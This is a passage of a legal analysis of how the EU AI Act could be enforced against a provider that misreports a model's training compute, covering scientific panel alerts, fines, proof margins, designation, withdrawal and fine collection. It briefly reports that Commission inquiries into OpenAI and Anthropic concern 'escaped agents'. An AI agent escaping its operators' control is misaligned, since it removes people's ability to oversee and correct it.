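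Complaints from downstream providers are poorly suited to disputes about compute. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) covers breaches of Articles 53 to 55, but the duty to notify the Commission is in Article 52. A complainant could argue instead that a wrong compute figure makes the technical documentation defective under Article 53, but it doesn't receive that documentation and would usually have to rely on published estimates.

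A downstream company may also be unwilling to accuse a supplier whose model its product depends on. If it does complain and the Commission opens proceedings as a result, the Commission must let the company comment before closing them without a fine.

Research groups such as Epoch AI can't use Article 89 unless they also build AI systems on the model. They could try Article 85, which lets anyone complain to a national market surveillance authority about a suspected breach of the Act. The authority could then ask the Commission to use its powers. The Future of Life Institute thinks Article 85 could cover breaches by model providers, but acknowledges that the wording may limit it to AI systems.

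### Alerts from the scientific panel

Article 90 is the provision that deals most directly with unreported models. The scientific panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model meets the conditions for systemic risk, which include the 10^25 FLOP presumption. The panel doesn't have to prove how much compute the provider used. The European Commission's *Article 90* requires the alert to describe the facts and the panel's reasons, and allows it to include information that the panel gathered itself.

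Panel members can start preparing an alert on their own initiative, but at least 31 of the 60 must vote for it. The panel has the expertise to assess a compute estimate. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* lists compute measurement among the members' specialities, and one member, Marius Hobbhahn, co-wrote Epoch AI's guide to estimating training compute.

If the company in the worked case had published its weights, panel members could count the parameters and work out that the model would cross the threshold after 16.7 trillion tokens. They could reasonably suspect that it had done so, since Meta used almost as many tokens on a Llama 3 model less than a tenth of the size. If the weights were secret, the panel would have to rely on benchmark scores, press reports or a leak.

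The panel has few ways to gather evidence for itself. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* allows a member leading one of its tasks to ask the Commission to request information from a provider, if at least a third of the panel supports this. The AI Office can refuse if it finds the request unnecessary or disproportionate, or if it expects problems with data security. Three members can propose a public hearing to collect evidence. Outside estimators could explain their methods there, but a cloud company is unlikely to discuss a client's training run in public.

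An alert doesn't oblige the Commission to use its powers, and it gives the AI Office no new right to foreign records. If the Office follows up, it still has to get the evidence from the provider.

### Authorities in the country of training

A foreign government may be able to obtain records that the AI Office can't. Article 78(5) of the Act, in the Future of Life Institute's copy, allows exchanges with foreign regulators. These can in principle run in both directions, so an American regulator with a confidentiality agreement could send training records to the Commission. But the provision doesn't oblige foreign authorities to collect or share records.

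The main international forum for government AI testers is the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, launched in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members include the European Commission, the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan. They cooperate on testing methods and joint tests, but membership does not commit them to exchange companies' confidential records. The American and British institutes are not regulators in the usual sense and test models largely through voluntary agreements with developers, so it is doubtful whether Article 78(5) would cover them, and they have little reason to collect scheduler logs.

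American regulators may not hold the relevant records either. California's SB 53 applies only to models above 10^26 operations, so it imposes no duties on a developer for a model close to the EU threshold. Even if a US federal agency had the records, American law would generally forbid its officials to disclose trade secrets without legal authority.

The company could remove that obstacle by consenting. In merger cases, companies often sign waivers that let the Commission and American authorities share confidential information. An AI developer could do the same for its compute records. It could also send the records directly to the Commission, but a copy from another authority would be harder to alter afterwards.

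Cooperation with China looks much less likely, given the Ministry of Justice's order in the Nuctech case. For a model trained there, the AI Office will probably have to rely on published estimates, the model itself and whatever the provider chooses to send.

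## Penalties and decisions when a figure is false or cannot be checked

If a compute figure looks false or cannot be checked after the AI Office has gathered what evidence it can, the Commission can fine the provider, put the model in the strictest class on other grounds, or request changes, including taking the model off the market.

By 6 December 2026 the Commission had not fined any provider of a general-purpose AI model or opened formal proceedings against one. Stanciuc quotes a spokesperson as saying that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" to OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies most likely to face proceedings, and those cases concern escaped agents. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) notes that the Commission's investigation of X over its Grok tool, opened in January 2026, falls under the Digital Services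 Act. Any account of how a compute case would run therefore has to rely on the legal texts and older areas of EU law.

### Fines under Article 101

Under Article 101, in the European Commission's official text, the Commission can fine a provider that has intentionally or negligently

- infringed the relevant provisions of the Act;
- failed to comply with an Article 91 request, or supplied incorrect, incomplete or misleading information;
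- failed to comply with a measure requested under Article 93;
- failed to give access to a model for an evaluation under Article 92.

The Commission could fine a provider for infringing the Act if the provider trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP and never notified the Commission. Fines for false information don't depend on that threshold, so the Commission could also fine a company for lying about a model that stayed below it.

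Negligence is fairly easy to establish. In *Schenker* (2013), a competition case, the Court of Justice held that a company acts intentionally or negligently if it cannot be unaware that its conduct is anticompetitive, even if it does not know that it is breaking the rules. On similar reasoning, a provider that assumed 30% utilisation while its own dashboard showed 49% could hardly claim to have made an honest mistake.

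The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher:

| Annual turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| €50 billion | €1.5 billion | €1.5 billion |
| €300 million | €9 million | €15 million |

The two limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million. Below that, the €15 million limit is a larger share of turnover the smaller the company is, and for the company with €300 million it is 5%. Article 99, which governs fines concerning AI systems, caps fines for small firms at the lower of its two limits, but Article 101 has no such clause. The €15 million limit is comparable to the cost of training in the worked case, where 7.2 million chip-hours at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour would cost about $14 million.

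The Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement and keep the fine proportionate, so most fines should fall well below the maximum. The official text sets the same maximum for all four grounds for a fine. It does not contain the lower ceiling that Christoph gives, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, for providers that ignore information requests or refuse access to a model.

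It is less clear what the Commission can do if a provider keeps refusing. Article 101 mentions a "periodic penalty payment", a daily charge that EU regulators use to pressure companies into complying, but only in the sentence on how to set the amount. The sentence that grants the power to impose penalties covers only fines, and no provision sets a daily rate. The Commission would probably have to send a new request and impose a new fine each time.

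### Proving that a figure is incorrect

The Commission's guidelines tolerate a 30% error in compute estimates, so a figure is not meaningfully "incorrect" just because it differs from the true total.

In the worked case, the provider reports 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP and the AI Office suspects 1.26 × 10^25. The margin stretches the provider's figure to about 1.0 × 10^25. If the Office's own estimate could also be wrong by 30%, the true total might be as low as 8.8 × 10^24, which is inside the provider's margin. To rule that out, the Office needs an estimate accurate to about 20%:

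1 − (1.0 × 10^25 ÷ 1.26 × 10^25) ≈ 0.2

A compute estimate based on parameter and token counts from the provider's own files could reach that accuracy, but one based on benchmark scores could not. In competition cases, the EU courts give the company the benefit of any remaining doubt.

A more careful provider could stay inside the margin, for instance by reporting 9 × 10^24 when the true total is 1.1 × 10^25. Even if the Office proved the exact total, the Commission would have a weak case for false information and a much stronger one for failure to notify. The Commission would still have to show that the provider knew, or should have known, that it had crossed the threshold.

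The margin covers estimates of the total. It offers no cover for facts that the provider can simply count or look up, so the AI Office would do better to build its case on those:

| What the provider tells the AI Office | What would prove it false | Does the 30% margin help? |
|---|---|---|
| The run took 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP | Evidence of more than about 1.0 × 10^25 | Yes |
| The run had 1.28 million steps | Saved copies or logs showing 2.1 million | No |
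| The job list is complete | A scheduler entry for a job left off it | No |
| Nobody measured utilisation | A dashboard or an email with the measurement | No |

In 2017 the Commission fined Facebook €110 million for giving incorrect or misleading information about its 2014 purchase of WhatsApp, but did not reopen the merger. Facebook had told the Commission that it could not reliably match the two services' user accounts automatically. The Commission later found that this was already technically possible at the time and that Facebook staff knew it. A compute case could likewise rest on proof of what a company's engineers knew when it sent its answer.

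### When nobody can check the figure

Missing records leave the Commission in a worse position than false ones. A fine for refusing an information request does not establish how much compute the provider used, and the AI Act, unlike EU trade law, has no rule that lets the Commission decide the question from whatever facts it has. If the provider deleted its logs under a normal storage policy before any request arrived, even a fine is doubtful.

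A company whose true training compute is 1.26 × 10^25 FLOP could rationally refuse to provide information. It would risk a fine but might avoid the systemic-risk duties, which last as long as the model does.

### From investigation to fine

The European Commission's Implementing Regulation 2026/1755 sets out the procedure. The Commission can use all its powers over models before it opens proceedings, so a company may face a year of requests and an evaluation without a formal case against it. Opening proceedings signals that the Commission is considering a fine.

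Before that point, the Commission can order interim measures, including a ban on making the model available. It needs a prima facie finding of an infringement and an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. A misreported FLOP total alone would be unlikely to qualify. A provider could also argue that the Commission lacks this power, because Article 101 authorises it to adopt procedural rules for fines, and a temporary ban goes well beyond procedure.

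Before fining a provider, the Commission must send it preliminary findings. In the worked case these would set out the parameter count, the token count and the resulting compute estimate of 1.26 × 10^25. The provider then has at least 21 days to reply in writing, in up to 50 pages, not counting annexes that serve only as evidence. It must translate supporting documents that are not in an EU language, such as the notes a Chinese developer's engineers kept during the run. The Commission may ignore anything that arrives late. The regulation does not provide for an oral hearing, which companies can request in competition cases.

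Twenty-one days is enough to rerun the training code on a few dozen chips and measure the throughput, but it is very little time to reconstruct a whole run from archived files. An honest provider with a good explanation for its 30% figure ought to have that explanation ready well before the findings arrive.

The provider can see the Commission's file only after receiving the findings. Its outside lawyers and experts, who can normally see more than its own staff, then have one week to ask for further disclosure. An expert who goes to work for the provider or a competitor within three years of the investigation's end must report the move. Most people able to audit a large training run come from AI companies and might want to return to one, so finding a willing expert could be hard.

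The Commission can drop a case by formal decision, but can reopen the case if that decision rested on incomplete, incorrect or misleading information, such as altered logs.

#### Time limits

The five-year period for imposing a fine starts at different points for the two main charges, giving a false answer and failing to notify. A false answer is a single act, so the period starts when the provider sends it. If that happens on 1 March 2027, the Commission has until March 2032, and a further request in June 2029 would extend that to June 2034. The final limit is March 2037, plus any time the case spends in the EU courts. Failure to notify is more likely to count as continuing conduct. The period would then start only when the failure ends, so it would not start for a provider that never notifies.

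The Commission's record under the Digital Services Act suggests that fines will come slowly. According to Christoph, the Commission opened cases against X, TikTok, AliExpress and Meta soon after that law's duties for large platforms began to apply in August 2023, and none led to a fine in the first year. The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, two years after opening its case.

A provider can challenge a fine before the Court of Justice of the European Union, which has unlimited jurisdiction over the amount and may cancel, reduce or increase it. The judges could therefore examine the compute calculation themselves.

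### Designation without settling the compute dispute

The Commission can put a model in the strictest class without settling the argument about utilisation. Under Article 51, in the European Commission's text, it can do this if it decides that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models with high-impact capabilities. The Commission can make this decision, called designation, on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel.

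Annex XIII lists the criteria. Most of them don't depend on the disputed figure:

| Criterion | In the worked case | Does it turn on utilisation? |
|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 100 billion | No |
| Quality or size of the training data | 12.8 or 21 trillion training tokens, if the data was used once | Yes |
| Training compute, in FLOP or inferred from cost, time and energy | 7.2 million chip-hours over 30 days | Only if measured in FLOP |
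| Types of input and output | Text | No |
| Benchmarks, autonomy, adaptability, access to tools | Open to testing through the public API | No |
| Reach in the EU market | Presumed high at 10,000 registered business users in the EU | No |
| Registered end-users | In the provider's customer records | No |

The compute criterion is less strict here than in the 10^25 FLOP presumption. Both sides agree that 10,000 H100s ran for 30 days, so the Commission could cite the run's cost and length without settling the FLOP total. The provider still supplies the number of business users, but those customers are in the EU, where officials can ask them.

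The Commission must assess the criteria as a whole, according to Recital 111, but its help desk says that a model's autonomy or tool use "can be decisive".

A distilled model with low compute and excellent benchmark scores is the obvious candidate for designation. The model in the worked case is a poor candidate, even if the AI Office is right about its compute. The strictest class is meant for models that match the most advanced ones, and xAI's Grok 4 used about 40 times as much compute as the Office suspects here. The Commission would have to show that the model is unusually capable for its size, or rely on the model's reach. But it may find little evidence of reach for an open-weight model, because companies that download one don't register with anyone.

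Under Article 52, as published by the European Commission, a designated provider can ask for reassessment after six months, but only by giving new reasons that have arisen since the decision. Logs that existed before the decision would probably not count as new. A provider that thinks the designation was wrong from the start would have to challenge it in court.

#### What designation leaves open

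The guidelines distinguish two kinds of designation. If the Commission designates a model because the provider failed to notify, the systemic-risk duties apply from the day the model met the condition, and the provider may be fined for not notifying. For this, the Commission normally has to prove that the model crossed 10^25 FLOP. If the Commission relies on Annex XIII instead, it avoids the compute dispute, but the duties start only when the provider learns of the decision and don't cover the months or years before it.

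If the reported figure is false, it also stays in the provider's documentation, where it can affect firms that modify the model and rely on the one-third test. Suppose a firm in Berlin adds 3 × 10^24 FLOP to the model in the worked case. That is 39% of the reported total but 24% of the suspected one. Under the reported figure, the firm becomes a provider with all the systemic-risk duties, because the original model now has systemic risk, whereas it would have none of those duties under the suspected figure.

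Designation also would not settle how the provider counts compute for its next model. If nobody has tested the 30% assumption, the provider can use it again.

### Restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model

The European Commission's *Article 93* lets the Commission request that a provider

- take measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, on documentation and the authorised representative;
- reduce a systemic risk, if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about it;
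- restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it.

The Commission could use its power over documentation to make a provider correct its compute figure or explain its method. It could not use that power to make a provider notify, because notification is in Article 52. Withdrawing a model from the market is subject only to the general condition that a measure be "necessary and appropriate". A court would be unlikely to accept withdrawal as the first response to an underestimate, particularly when the Commission could have designated the model instead.

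Under Article 94 the provider would normally have at least ten working days to comment before a measure takes effect, and the AI Office may hold a structured dialogue first. If a provider of a model with systemic risk offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and end the matter. This option is poorly suited to compute disputes because promising to measure utilisation properly doesn't reduce systemic risk.

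The Commission has begun to mention in public its power to restrict, withdraw or recall models. Asked about OpenAI's agents on 11 September 2026, its spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission could do so "in extreme cases and where necessary", Cornelißen reports.

In theory, market access is the Commission's strongest source of pressure on a provider with no assets in the EU to seize. If the company with a turnover of €300 million makes €60 million of its sales to European customers each year, losing those sales would cost it four times the maximum fine annually. But the penalty for ignoring an Article 93 request is a fine under Article 101, which the company can also ignore. Article 93 applies only to providers, so the Commission cannot use it to make a cloud company or an app store cut off the model.

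The remaining incentive to comply is the provider's own interest in staying in the EU market. In March 2023 the Italian data protection authority ordered OpenAI, which then had no establishment in the EU, to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy, changed its privacy notices and controls, and restored access about four weeks later. A company that wants European customers, many of which have their own compliance departments, will probably respond similarly, but one that earns little in Europe may not.

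### Collecting a fine

Under Article 299 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU), a Commission decision imposing a fine is enforceable inside the EU without a court judgment. A national authority checks only that the document is authentic. The Commission can then use the ordinary debt-collection procedures of the member state where the company's assets are. Challenging the fine in court does not automatically delay payment, though in competition cases the Commission usually accepts a bank guarantee while an appeal is pending.

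The European Commission's Implementing Regulation allows five years to collect a fine from the day it becomes final. Any step towards enforcement, by the Commission or by a member state at its request, restarts the period.

Article 299 applies only within the EU. American courts generally refuse to enforce other countries' fines, and a Chinese court would be unlikely to enforce one imposed by the Commission. The Commission would therefore have to look for the provider's property in the EU, such as bank balances, trade marks, shares in a subsidiary or money owed by European customers. The subsidiary's own assets are harder to seize because it is a separate company and Article 101 provides for fines on the provider.

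The company that earns €60 million a year in Europe receives about €5 million a month. Seizing three months of payments would cover the maximum fine if its customers pay by invoice, but there may be almost nothing to seize if they pay in advance by card through an American payment company.

Fines can be hard to collect from companies outside the EU. Between 2022 and 2024, the data protection authorities of Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands fined Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, about €90 million in total, and it has reportedly paid none of it. Most developers of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP are easier to collect from because they have European offices and large European customers. The difficult cases are likely to be smaller developers that sell only through an API or publish their weights.

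### Open weights and providers that leave

A recall has little effect on a model that people have already downloaded. The Act defines "recall" only for AI systems, as returning them to the provider, taking them out of service or disabling their use. A provider that has published its model's weights can delete its own page and change the licence for new users, but it cannot recall copies on other people's computers in any of these ways. The Commission could still fine the provider, or designate the model so that the provider has to assess its risks, but neither would change what the copies can do.

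Leaving the EU after a dispute over compute does not erase a provider's past infringements, but it moves the provider's revenue, and probably most of the assets the Commission could have seized, out of the EU. European customers lose the model, and the AI Office loses most of its power to obtain evidence. The Commission's threat to withdraw a model is therefore most useful when the provider complies before the Commission has to act on it.

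### Reactions of foreign governments

There has not been a fine under the AI Act, so no government appears to have reacted officially to one. How governments have acted in related disputes gives some idea of what to expect.

China went furthest in 2026, when its Ministry of Justice prohibited cooperation with the EU in the Nuctech case. If the ministry issued a similar order over a compute investigation, a Chinese developer could break Chinese law by paying an EU fine. A developer with assets in the EU would have to disobey either China or the EU, while one without EU assets could simply follow the Chinese order.

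The United States has so far applied pressure through trade threats and personal sanctions. In February 2025 President Trump signed a memorandum threatening tariffs on countries whose fines and rules target American technology companies. In December 2025, the month the Commission fined X, the US State Department announced visa bans on Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner, and four others it accused of pressing platforms to censor Americans. Both moves came before the Commission gained enforcement powers over AI models, and neither concerned compute. A fine of €1.5 billion on an American developer would be many times larger than the one on X, and the Commission would have to expect a US response.

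The US government can also cut off European users' access to a model. Cornelißen cites the US blocks on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 as a sign of how quickly a model version can become unavailable. Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026) reported that Commission officials planned to visit San Francisco on 28 May, shortly before the blocks, to ask Anthropic to make Mythos available in the EU. It would be awkward for the Commission to threaten to withdraw a developer's model from the market over a compute figure while asking the same developer for access to its best model.
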